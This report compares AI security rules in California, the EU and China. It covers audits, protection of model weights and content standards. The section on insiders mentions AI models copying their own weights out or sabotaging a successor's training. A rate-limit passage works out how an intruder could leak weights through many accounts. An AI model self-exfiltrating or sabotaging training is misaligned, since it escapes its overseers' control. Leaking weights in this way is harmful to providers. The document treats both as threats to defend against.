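Since January 2026, California's privacy rules have required certain companies to complete a cybersecurity audit every year, even if they haven't had a breach. The FTC, by contrast, ordered assessments of Illuminate only after an intruder had copied millions of students' records. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) wrote the rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), the state's general privacy law. Ropes & Gray's *California's CCPA Cybersecurity Audit Rule Takes Effect* (2026) calls the audit requirement the first of its kind among state privacy laws.

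### Which companies, and by when

The audit is compulsory for a business whose handling of personal information "presents significant risk to consumers' security". Consumers here are residents of California. Under the CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), a business can meet this description in two ways:

- It earned at least half of the previous year's revenue from selling personal information or sharing it for targeted advertising.
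- Its revenue exceeds the Act's general threshold, which the state adjusts for inflation, and in the previous year it handled the personal information of at least 250,000 consumers or households, or the sensitive personal information of at least 50,000 consumers.

Sensitive information includes passport numbers, precise location, genetic data, health information, and anything about a child the business knows is under 16. A start-up below the revenue threshold is exempt however many users it has, unless it makes most of its money from selling or sharing their data.

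The largest companies go first:

| Annual revenue | First audit covers | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Over $100 million in 2026 | 2027 | 1 April 2028 |
| $50 million to $100 million in 2027 | 2028 | 1 April 2029 |
| Under $50 million in 2028 | 2029 | 1 April 2030 |

Each audit covers 12 months starting on 1 January, and the business then has three months to finish the report. After April 2030, the deadline no longer depends on revenue. A business that meets the criteria on 1 January must have an audit covering that year.

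### A chatbot company works out its date

Suppose a company sells a chatbot to the public and offers the same model to businesses through an API. It earned $60 million in 2026 and $90 million in 2027, all from subscriptions and API fees, and 400,000 Californians used the chatbot in 2027.

The company sells no personal information, so only the second route applies. Its revenue is above the Act's threshold and it has more than 250,000 Californian users, so it needs an audit. It earned too little in 2026 for the first group, but its 2027 revenue puts it in the second group, so its first audit covers 2028 and the report is due on 1 April 2029.

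A chatbot can quickly reach the threshold of 250,000 users in California. Californians make up a little under 12% of the US population, so a service with users spread evenly across the country would reach it with about 2.2 million users. A company with only 150,000 Californian users would still need an audit if a third of them, or 50,000, discussed their own illnesses with the chatbot, because health information is sensitive. To count those users, the company would have to search users' conversations, which would intrude on their privacy.

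The deadlines leave a gap for fast-growing companies. If the chatbot company's revenue had doubled to $120 million in 2027 and kept rising, it would fit none of the three groups, because its revenue was too low in 2026 for the first and too high afterwards for the other two. Read literally, the rules would require its first audit for 2031, with a report in April 2032, three years later than if it had grown more slowly. This is probably a drafting error, because the agency meant the phase-in to give smaller companies more time. The Act itself calls for annual audits, so a company would be unwise to rely on the gap.

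### The 18 components

The rules list 18 components of a security programme, which fall into eight groups:

| Subject | Components |
|---|---|
| Who can get in | Authentication; accounts and access |
| What the company holds | Inventory of data and equipment; retention and disposal |
| Protection of data and machines | Encryption; secure configuration; antivirus; separation of networks; control of ports and services |
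| Search for weaknesses | Scans, penetration tests and outside reports; secure software development |
| Detection | Log management; network monitoring and defences |
| Staff | Awareness of new threats; training |
| Suppliers | Oversight of service providers and others who receive data |
| Recovery | Response to incidents; business continuity and backups |

The auditor, not the company's managers, decides which components apply. An earlier draft would have required the company to explain each component it left out, but the agency dropped this to simplify compliance. A reader of the final report may therefore not learn why the auditor skipped a component.

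The auditor looks for multi-factor authentication, including phishing-resistant methods for staff and suppliers. A strong password, for example, has at least eight characters, isn't on a list of common passwords, and hasn't been reused.

The rules don't address whether an API key, which is a single factor, is enough. If an engineer's program can read the chatbot company's stored conversations with only a permanent key, an auditor has good grounds to report a weakness.

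**Accounts and access.** Each person, account and application should have access only to the personal information that its work requires. The agency added "account" and "application" after the first round of comments, so the criterion also covers programs and their keys. The company should withdraw access when someone leaves or changes jobs, though the rules set no deadline like Illuminate's 30 days. It should also have few privileged accounts and use them only when necessary. LiteLLM's experimental platform would have done badly on this criterion because it stored a token with the owner's full permissions.

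Several commenters asked for explicit rules on API keys, AI agents and other "non-human identities", requiring companies to give each one a named owner and to replace or revoke it when it was no longer needed. The CPPA replied that the access component already covered the subject more broadly. That component covers excessive permissions but doesn't mention replacing keys on a schedule, so the auditor has to take that criterion from another source.

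The auditor examines how the company stores its logs centrally, how long it keeps them and whether anyone monitors them. The rules set no minimum retention period. If the chatbot company deletes its logs after a week, the auditor has to judge whether that is reasonable for its size and the data it holds.

**Penetration testing.** This component also covers internal and external network scans and programmes through which outsiders can report flaws. Illuminate must commission a penetration test every year, but California sets no interval. The audit must assess a specific year, though, so a test from 18 months before that year began would be poor evidence.

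The auditor checks whether the company's contracts with its service providers meet the CCPA's requirements and whether the company enforces them. A contract must let the company take reasonable steps to verify how a provider uses its data. The rules suggest automated scans, manual reviews, and audits or tests at least once every 12 months. A company that never uses these rights may find it harder to argue that it had no reason to suspect the provider of misusing the data.

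### An audit without a pass mark

These components define what the auditor examines, but the agency says they don't require a company to adopt any particular safeguard. A company with no multi-factor authentication can still complete a valid audit, but the report must describe the weakness in detail and include the company's plan and timetable for fixing it. If the company does nothing, the same weakness should appear in the next report. California law separately requires reasonable security, so a company that ignores its auditor's findings is also creating evidence that could be used against it.

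A favourable finding requires more than written policies. The auditor must assess how the company carries out and enforces them, and the report must explain how well they prevent intrusions and loss of access to data. As in the Illuminate order, the report must name and justify the evidence behind its findings, which cannot rest mainly on managers' assurances. For the chatbot company, the auditor should draw any sample of staff departures from the whole of 2028.

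### Who may audit, and who signs

The auditor must know both cybersecurity and how to audit it, and must follow accepted professional standards, such as those of the AICPA or the International Organization for Standardization. The auditor may be an employee. California is more lenient on this point than the FTC, which required Illuminate to use an outside auditor and kept the power to veto the choice.

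An auditor may not take part in work that they might later assess, such as writing the company's security procedures, preparing its documents or running its defences. The auditor may recommend a fix as part of a finding, but may not otherwise advise on the cybersecurity programme. An audit firm that wrote the chatbot company's access policy in 2027 probably could not assess that policy in 2028.

If the company uses its own staff for the audit, the most senior auditor must report to an executive who isn't directly responsible for cybersecurity. That executive also sets the auditor's pay and conducts any performance review. At the chatbot company, this could be the finance chief but not the security chief. The finished report must go to an executive who runs the security programme, because that person can act on it.

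The agency first wanted internal auditors to report to the board of directors. It dropped this idea after companies objected, but critics then said the board was the better choice. One comment cited a survey in which over 90% of companies had a reporting line between internal audit and the board. The agency replied that auditors may also report to the board. But they must still report to an executive, who may be a close colleague of the security chief.

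By 1 April, the company must also submit a certification through the agency's website. An executive responsible for compliance with the audit rules certifies that the company has completed the audit and states the months the audit covered. The executive declares under penalty of perjury that the information is true and that the company made no attempt to influence the auditor's decisions. The certification doesn't include the findings, so an executive can honestly sign it even if the audit found serious problems.

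The company doesn't routinely send the agency the report itself. The company and the auditor must each keep the relevant documents for at least five years, so an investigator could later compare the report with the evidence. The highest-ranking auditor signs a statement that the review was independent. That statement would be false if the auditor had signed conclusions written by somebody else, the practice Delve's accuser alleged.

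### Reusing an audit made for another purpose

A company may reuse an earlier audit or assessment if it meets all of California's requirements, either alone or with additions. One example in the rules is an audit that uses version 2.0 of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework.

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary guide for organisations of any kind. It describes the results that good security should achieve under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. One result under "protect" is that the organisation manages the identities and credentials of its users, services and hardware. A company describes which results it achieves now and which it wants to achieve, then plans how to close the gap. The framework doesn't specify how long an API key may last or who should check the work, and NIST doesn't certify companies that follow it.

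The chatbot company's security team could therefore use the framework to assess itself, but that wouldn't meet California's audit requirement because the team would be judging its own work. An independent auditor could take criteria from the same framework, test the controls and cover anything else California requires.

A dozen comments asked the agency to go further, and several wanted it to accept an ISO 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 audit as compliance in itself. The agency refused, because using another framework doesn't guarantee a thorough, independent audit focused on consumers' personal information. Suppose the chatbot company has a SOC 2 Type II report on its API for July 2027 to June 2028:

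| California's requirement | What the SOC 2 report offers | What the auditor must add |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2028 | January to June | July to December |
| The whole system that handles personal information | The API | The public chatbot and its stored conversations |
| Every applicable component | The controls that managers listed | Components they omitted, such as deletion of old data |
| A plan for each significant weakness | Exceptions in the tests | The plan and its timetable |

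The next SOC 2 report would cover the missing months, but its period would not end until June 2029, almost three months after California's deadline. The company would do better to move its SOC 2 period to the calendar year. The company would not have to explain in writing how the reused work meets each rule, because the agency removed that requirement too.

### Weights, rate limits and business secrets

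California's audit protects personal information and people's access to it. The rules don't mention model weights, but an auditor has a better argument for examining them under the Act than under the Illuminate order. According to the CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, an amendment in force since January 2025 added AI systems "capable of outputting personal information" to the formats that personal information can take.

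If the chatbot company trained its model on users' conversations and the model can repeat a user's address, its weights arguably hold personal information. The access, encryption and logging components would then apply to every copy of the weights. The agency has also named leaks from trained models as a risk to the people whose data was used in training.

The argument doesn't apply to every model. The Act excludes publicly available information, so a model that can reproduce only published facts about politicians wouldn't qualify. A company could also claim that its model has memorised nothing private, which an auditor might find hard to disprove. The final layer that Carlini and colleagues recovered would be even harder to describe as anyone's personal information.

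Rate limits aren't among the 18 components either. The closest component is network monitoring, which includes tools that detect bots, failed logins and activity that cuts off access to personal information. An auditor could test a limit that stops a thief from trying thousands of file numbers, or one that keeps a flood of requests from locking users out of their saved conversations. A rival who collects coding answers through a hundred paid accounts isn't stealing personal information or locking users out of it. The auditor may examine further components, so the chatbot company could ask for a test of how it links accounts, but the rules don't require one.

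The audits protect business customers' secrets only indirectly. A confidential design that a manufacturer sends to the chatbot company isn't personal information, although the name of the engineer who sent it may be. The audit would cover a log that stores both, and the log's access controls would protect the design as well. If the company kept designs in a separate store that held no personal information and couldn't be used to reach any, the auditor could leave that store out. During the rulemaking, the agency narrowed its definition of an "information system" to make clear that the audits focus on personal information.

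It is less clear whether the audit must cover personal information that business customers send through the API. Some commenters asked the agency to exclude data that a company handles only as a service provider. The agency declined, replying that the audit would address the personal information "processed by the business", which could include customers' data.

The chatbot company's API customers may need their own audits. The CCPA doesn't cover information subject to California's Insurance Code, which may exclude many of the insurer's claim letters, but an online shop that uses the API to answer complaints could need an audit. The shop's information system includes the resources it uses to process personal information, even if another company owns them. The chatbot company must give the shop's auditor all the relevant information the auditor requests about how it handles the shop's data,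 and must not misrepresent the facts. The auditor could therefore ask who can read the prompt log. Otherwise, API customers have to settle this by contract or trust the chatbot company.

### Objections to the cost and scope

The rules took several years to write. The CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) mentions multiple hearings and hundreds of public comments. Many companies objected to the annual cycle. Ten comments in the second round criticised it as costly, and some proposed a full audit every three years with smaller checks in between, much as under ISO 27001. The agency answered that the Act itself requires an annual audit.

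Others thought the thresholds were too low or the audits too expensive for small firms. The agency replied that a business doesn't need an audit merely because the CCPA applies to it, and that most of the rules' costs would fall on companies with revenues above $28 million that handle a lot of personal information. Its *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, however, reports effects on small businesses, jobs and the state's competitiveness.

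Service providers raised concerns about the time they would spend answering their customers' auditors. If an AI company's API has 2,000 customers that need audits, and each customer's auditor takes up four hours of staff time, the company spends 8,000 hours a year, roughly the work of four full-time employees. Providers asked for permission to give every customer a standard package of certificates and reports, but the agency declined to define one. A provider can still offer its SOC 2 report first, though the auditor may ask for more.

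Companies also feared that a detailed list of weaknesses would help attackers, and wanted to withhold trade secrets. The agency refused a general exemption because, it said, a thorough audit has to record weaknesses and the rules don't require companies to file the report with the state. That addresses the risk of a leak from the agency, but an intruder could still find the report in the company's own files and learn which weaknesses it hadn't yet fixed.

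BSA, a software industry group, welcomed many of the agency's May 2025 changes in its *Comments on Revised Proposed Regulations* (2025) but asked for more. EPIC (2025) complained that every new draft had weakened consumer protection under pressure from industry lobbyists and Governor Gavin Newsom. The changes to the audit rules partly support this complaint. The agency removed the board's duties and the requirement that companies report their spending on repairs. It also dropped "zero trust" from the list of components an auditor must consider. This approach keeps checking users and devices after they have logged in, which can limit the damage from a stolen credential. An auditor may still assess it.

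Another critic called the delay of up to five years unjustified, since many companies already have similar audits. The agency defended the phase-in as a way to reduce costs. The chatbot company could therefore operate throughout 2026 and 2027 without a California audit, even though it stores conversations from 400,000 residents.

Two comments proposed a legal defence against consumers' lawsuits after a breach for companies that had completed their audits in good faith. The agency said the Act gave it no power to create one. If thieves steal the chatbot company's conversations in 2030, its audit report may help to show that it took reasonable care, or may show that it had known about the weakness for a year.

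## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

California's audits and the FTC's order against Illuminate protect personal information, so they cover model weights only if the weights contain such information. The EU's AI Act instead requires the makers of the most capable models to protect the models themselves. The insurer's claim letters fall mainly under the EU's separate data-protection law.

The Act's main security duties are in Articles 15 and 55. Article 15 applies to certain AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants. Article 55 applies to certain general-purpose models, such as the ones behind Claude and ChatGPT, which customers can build into many systems.

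### Article 15: high-risk systems

Article 15 covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. Annex I lists laws on products such as medical devices and lifts, and AI that keeps one of these products safe can be high-risk too. The insurer's letter summariser falls under neither annex. If the insurer built a system on the same model to price people's health cover, it would become the provider of a high-risk system and would have to comply with Article 15.

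Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life (European Commission, *Article 15*). The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must withstand attempts by outsiders to change how it works or what it produces. Where appropriate, the provider must also defend against poisoned training data, tampered components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The article sets no figures. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies shortcomings in both this article and Article 55.

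An insurer that rents its model through an API can't inspect the training data. The Act therefore requires a written agreement in which the supplier promises the information, technical access and help that the insurer needs to comply. An amendment in July 2026 made breaches of this rule punishable by a fine.

### Article 55: the most capable models

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for those models and their physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised access and theft, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets.

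The two articles apply from different dates:

| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55, new models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Article 55, models on the market before then | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Article 15, uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15, products in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 15 because technical standards and national authorities were late. It also clarified that a company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. A significant change to the design ends this exemption, and systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. An API customer may find it hard to keep its design unchanged, because providers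 retire old models.

### The attacker in the code of practice

"Adequate" protection is as vague as the "reasonable" security in the FTC's cases. On 10 July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that providers can use to show they comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only five to 15 providers would be subject to these duties.

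Commitment 6 of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers that sign the code to write down which attackers they intend to stop. This "Security Goal" must include insiders and "non-state external threats", which are groups roughly as capable as ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. These groups already have major equipment for cyberattacks but no access to the target.

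This definition is more useful to an auditor than the word "adequate". A budget of €1 million for ten people over four months comes to €25,000 per person per month, so a large provider could afford to hire a team of about that strength to attack its own systems. If the team copied the weights, the provider would have missed its goal.

The commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief could download the better model instead. It also ends when the provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them. The code doesn't specify how to compare the two models' capabilities, so a provider could claim the exemption for a model that is worse than a public one at coding but better at, for example, finding software flaws.

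### RAND's five security levels

The code's attacker closely matches one in *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which RAND (2024) set out five levels of security. Each level should be enough to stop a particular kind of attacker:

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
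| 3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's hackers on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The code's minimum goal corresponds to level 3 in RAND's report, but with amounts in euros instead of dollars. The example framework in *Safety Security Framework*, by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, named level 3 as the minimum. The final code doesn't name a level and mentions RAND's report only as an example of guidance that a provider can compare its measures with.

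Signing the code doesn't prove that a company has reached RAND's level 3. RAND lists measures for each level, whereas the code lets a provider replace the code's listed measures with others that achieve the same objectives. The code may also demand more than level 3, because a provider's security goal must cover any other attackers it expects, given what its models can do. A company whose model could greatly help a foreign army would struggle to justify planning only for criminals. But the code doesn't specify when a provider must plan for state hackers.

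The levels rest on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 from leading AI companies and six from national security agencies, and reports that they sometimes disagreed strongly. To estimate which attackers could carry out which attacks, RAND averaged the experts' opinions and rounded the results, though most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. The levels provide a useful shared vocabulary, but they don't measure the chance of a theft.

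### Why a thief would want the file

RAND concentrated on weights because they are the product of all the money spent on training. It cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model would have cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief would also need the model's architecture, but might be able to work it out from the weights.

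RAND knew of at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had leaked beyond recovery by 2024. It cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Unlike a stolen API key, which a provider can revoke within seconds, stolen weights remain usable, and the thief can run them without rate limits, content checks or logs.

### From storage to use

The code lists protections for the weights at each stage:

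| Where the weights are | Protection in the code | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| On any device | A secure register of every device and location that stores them | A forgotten copy |
| On their way to an unapproved device | Access controls, and an alert if someone copies them | An employee who saves them to a laptop |
| On a disk or in transit | Encryption with at least 256-bit security, with the keys in a protected chip | A stolen disk or tapped cable |
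| In temporary storage | Decryption only for legitimate use, into memory that doesn't keep data | Readable copies left behind |
| In use | Confidential computing where appropriate | Someone who controls the machine |
| In a data centre | Entry only for staff who need it, and regular inspections | A person who walks in |

In confidential computing, the processor runs a program in a sealed area whose contents even the machine's administrator can't read. The hardware can also prove to another computer which program is running there, which is called attestation. The sealed area matters because a model can't ordinarily run on encrypted weights, so a readable copy has to exist at some point.

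Nobody can guess a 256-bit key, so a thief would do better to attack a program that already has permission to read the weights. The code of practice calls for "hardened" interfaces to reduce this risk. The provider approves only the people and software that need access, requires a second login factor, and checks the approvals at least every six months, twice as often as the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix requires. A security team or an automated tool must review the interface's source code for flaws. The provider should also limit how many people can bypass the interface.

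### A rate limit that protects weights

One of the code's examples of hardening is a limit on how fast an interface can send data out. The limit works because model weights are large. According to RAND, the most capable models are terabytes in size, which gives the defender an advantage.

If a model's weights take up two terabytes, a thief could copy them in about 33 minutes over a connection that carries one gigabyte a second, perhaps before anyone read an alert. At one megabyte a second, copying would take about 23 days, so a security team that reviewed the traffic weekly would find the theft before the thief had copied a third of the weights.

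The limit has to apply to everything that leaves the machines holding the weights. Suppose an intruder inside the service disguised pieces of the weights as ordinary answers and sent them to a customer account. At 400,000 tokens a minute and about four bytes per token, one account would receive 1.6 megabytes a minute and need almost two and a half years to receive all the weights. A hundred accounts could do it in nine days without any of them exceeding its own limit.

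Providers can also harden an interface by restricting what it returns, as OpenAI and Google did after researchers recovered part of a model through an API. But the code lists no measure against distillers, who don't need the weights. A provider could therefore follow every item on the list without looking for linked accounts.

Rate limits do not protect the ideas behind a model either. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that someone can pass on such an idea in a brief conversation or learn it from a glance at a screen. It lists 44 ways to steal these insights and proposes a separate set of five security levels for them.

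### Insiders, including the model

The code's definition of an insider covers disgruntled employees, senior managers and industrial spies who get themselves hired, as well as AI models. A model that can write and run programs might try to copy its own weights to another computer, which the code calls self-exfiltration, or sabotage the training of its successor.

The code lists background checks on anyone who might get access to the model weights, and training in how to recognise and report a threat. It also calls for "periodic personnel integrity testing" but doesn't explain how to do it. A provider might have a stranger offer an engineer money for a file and see whether the engineer reports it. The code also lists sandboxes, closed environments where a model can run programs without reaching the rest of the network. The provider should also check the training data for signs of tampering.

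If someone steals the weights, or the model copies them out itself, the provider must send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The provider must then update the report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final version within 60 days after that. California's audit rules contain no equivalent duty to report stolen weights.

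### Who signed, and what the others must show

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

A company that doesn't sign the code still has to obey Article 55. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), it can demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods. The Commission warns in its guidelines that such a company may receive more requests for information, and suggests that it compare its own measures with the code's and explain the gaps. For example, a company that doesn't use confidential computing could explain how it keeps administrators from reading weights in memory. A signatory that departs from the listed measures has to give much the same explanation, so the main advantage of signing is that the company and the regulator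 know in advance which objectives the company must address.

The European Union's 2026 regulation states that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A company that signs the code can use it as evidence of compliance with the Act, but the Commission may still conclude that the company's security is inadequate. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* contradicts the regulation by suggesting that regulators will assume a company that follows the code complies with the Act.

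### What a harmonised standard would change

To create a harmonised standard, the Commission asks a European standards body to turn a legal requirement into technical specifications. Experts draft the standard, national standards bodies comment and vote on it, and the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Once that reference is published, authorities must presume that a company meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. They can still challenge the company, but they must show why the presumption is wrong.

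The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements the standard covers. If a standard covered poisoned training data but not attacks on confidentiality, a company that followed it would have to show in some other way that it met the confidentiality requirements. Under *Article 55*, providers of the most capable models may rely on a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard is published.

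The standard most relevant to Article 15's security requirements is prEN 18282, on the cybersecurity of AI systems. It is still a draft, as "pr" indicates, so following it creates no presumption of conformity. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (July 2026) explained that the postponement would give the EU's standards committee time to publish the Act's standards. Because prEN 18282 concerns AI systems, finishing it wouldn't settle what Article 55 requires of a model provider.

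EN 304 223, a standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It grew out of the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which concentrates on problems that ordinary software doesn't have, such as poisoned data and instructions hidden in documents that a model will read. After a public consultation, the UK government added a principle covering what happens when a company retires a model or transfers it or its training data to someone else. For a provider, that includes finding and deleting the old weights. The "EN" marks it as a European standard, but it would create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act only if the Commission published a reference to it for that purpose.

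The 2026 regulation gives some products another way to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. A high-risk system covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of connected devices and software, counts as meeting them if it satisfies the conditions in that act.

### What the AI Office can demand

Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it must send the AI Office a report describing its Security Goal, every security measure, and how the measures meet the goal. The signatory may remove details only if national security law requires it. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report every six months. If managing a serious risk requires it, the signatory must also publish a summary, but it can leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken its defences.

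The company writes this report itself, much as managers describe their own system for a SOC 2 audit. To check it, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand documents and information under Article 91. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model if the documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk. It can appoint independent experts for the evaluation and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. Through an API, the experts could see what the model does, but not who can copy its weights. To judge security, they would need access lists, logs and the results of authorized test attacks.

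If the Commission finds a problem, it can ask the provider to fix it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider can recall a model offered through an API by switching it off, but this would not affect a stolen copy.

With some exceptions, the 2026 regulation gives the AI Office further powers over AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model. AI Office officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and get help from the police if someone obstructs them. They can also bring in outside auditors. They cannot carry out these inspections outside the EU, so if a company keeps its model's weights in an American data centre, the AI Office has to rely on ordering the company to provide access. National authorities would still oversee the insurer's own pricing system.

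### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine for breaching Article 55 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to refusing the Commission's requests for documents or access.

The maximum fine for breaching Article 15 is also €15 million or 3% of revenue, but for small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies. A company with 300 employees and revenue of €90 million could be fined at most €2.7 million for breaching Article 15, but up to €15 million for breaching Article 55.

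The AI Office can also impose a penalty on the makers of AI systems under its supervision for each day they refuse an inspection or ignore an order. The penalty is capped at 5% of average daily revenue, so a company that earns €3.65 billion a year, or €10 million a day, would pay up to €500,000 a day.

The Commission couldn't use its powers over models until 2 August 2026, so for its first year Article 55 was binding but carried no penalty. Article 15 doesn't apply until December 2027. National authorities also gained their enforcement powers in August 2026, but Data Protection Report notes that in practice a country can begin enforcement only once it has set up its authority.

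Staffing may also limit enforcement. When the code came out, its lead drafters urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team working on the Act to 200. They also warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years, which would leave fewer staff for each model unless the Commission raised the threshold.

### Which duties need an independent audit

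Most of these security duties rest on the provider's own assessment. The exceptions depend on the kind of system:

| Duty | Who assesses compliance |
|---|---|
| Article 15, most uses in Annex III | The provider |
| Article 15, biometric systems | A notified body, unless the provider applies harmonised standards in full and chooses to assess itself |
| Article 15, products in Annex I | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |
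| Article 55 | The provider, subject to later checks by the Commission |
| The code, tests of the model's behaviour | Independent evaluators as well as the provider, with two exceptions |
| The code, security of the weights | The provider, with outside reviewers if its own expertise is inadequate |

A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has approved to check products before they go on sale. If the AI Office supervises a system that needs such a check, the Commission hires the notified body and the provider pays.

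The delay in the standards also affects who assesses a system. A company that makes a biometric system can avoid an outside assessment only by applying harmonised standards, so it needs a notified body until those standards exist. Manufacturers of some Annex I products may likewise assess their own products only if they have applied standards or official specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. For most uses in Annex III, including the insurer's pricing system, the provider assesses its own system whether or not a standard exists.

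The code is much stricter about outside tests of a model's behaviour than about outside tests of its security. A signatory must have independent evaluators test whether the model could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon. The signatory can skip this only if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the signatory searched early and found no qualified evaluators. The evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the signatory. Under the code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most tests.

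For the security of model weights, the code calls for regular independent reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and then only as appropriate to the risk. The provider judges its own expertise, so a large company with a respected security team could decide that it needs no outside reviewer, even though its weights may be the most valuable to steal. The code also calls for frequent red-teaming and for bug bounties on public services. But the company can use its own employees for red-teaming, and outsiders looking for flaws in a public API will rarely get to test the data centre's physical access controls.

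If the company commissions an outside security review, it must include any available report in its submission to the AI Office, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. Customers have no right to see the report. The code's security commitment was written to stop theft of the model, so to learn who can read the insurer's prompts, the insurer would still have to ask for a SOC 2 report or negotiate a right to audit.

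## China's security standard for generative AI services

China's standard for public AI services sets numerical requirements, while the EU AI Act requires "adequate" security without setting a figure. For example, the Chinese standard requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to test questions to be free of listed risks. Most of its figures measure whether a model produces forbidden content, not whether an intruder can reach customers' data.

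### Who needs an assessment

The legal duty comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven government departments issued together in 2023 and AGORA has archived in English. The Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, including services sold through an API. They exempt a company that uses the technology without offering it to the public, so an insurer in Shanghai could use a model to summarise claim letters for its own staff without an assessment.

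Article 17 of the Measures requires a security assessment from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", meaning roughly those that could sway opinion or move people to act together. The Measures don't define the phrase. According to the Library of Congress (2023), an earlier draft would have required every provider to apply for an assessment before serving the public.

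In AGORA's translation, Article 17 requires providers to "carry out" the assessment, whereas the Library of Congress says they apply for one to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, the provider assesses its service, and the authorities can inspect it and demand an explanation of its training data and algorithms. Article 17 doesn't require an independent auditor.

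The provider must also file its algorithms with the regulator, and update or cancel the filing when circumstances change. 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) describes two procedures for the service itself. A generative AI service completes a filing with the national regulator. An application that directly calls a model somebody else has filed, for instance through an API, registers with the local internet office instead. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed a filing and 955 applications had registered. Each live application must show users the name of its model and the filing or registration number.

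If the insurer built a chatbot for its public website on a filed model, it could not rely on the model company's filing. The police ministry's cybersecurity bureau made this point in December 2026, according to 每日经济新闻's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026). A company that offers an application to the public must complete its own registration and security assessment.

### What the standard means by security

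The detailed requirements are in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, by the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China. It took effect on 1 November 2025. About 40 organisations helped draft it, including Alibaba's cloud company, DeepSeek, MiniMax and a research institute of the police ministry.

The Chinese word *anquan* in the title can mean either "security" or "safety". The drafters' own English title uses "security". CSET's translators mostly chose "safety", because they thought the text was mainly about preventing accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate attacks. An appendix lists 31 risks in training data and generated content:

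| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Incitement to overthrow the socialist system; harm to the national image; pornography; false and harmful information |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, sex, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringement of intellectual property; disclosure of trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation; infringement of privacy |
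| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance |

A leaked trade secret and a joke about certain officials could therefore both count as security failures. The list covers the content of the data and the answers, so it doesn't include the theft of a model or an API key.

### From training data to a live service

A provider must sample each source of training data, such as a website, before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", the provider may not use that source. The provider must check again after collection and filter all the data before training. It must also have records of where the data came from, and consent or another legal basis for using any personal information.

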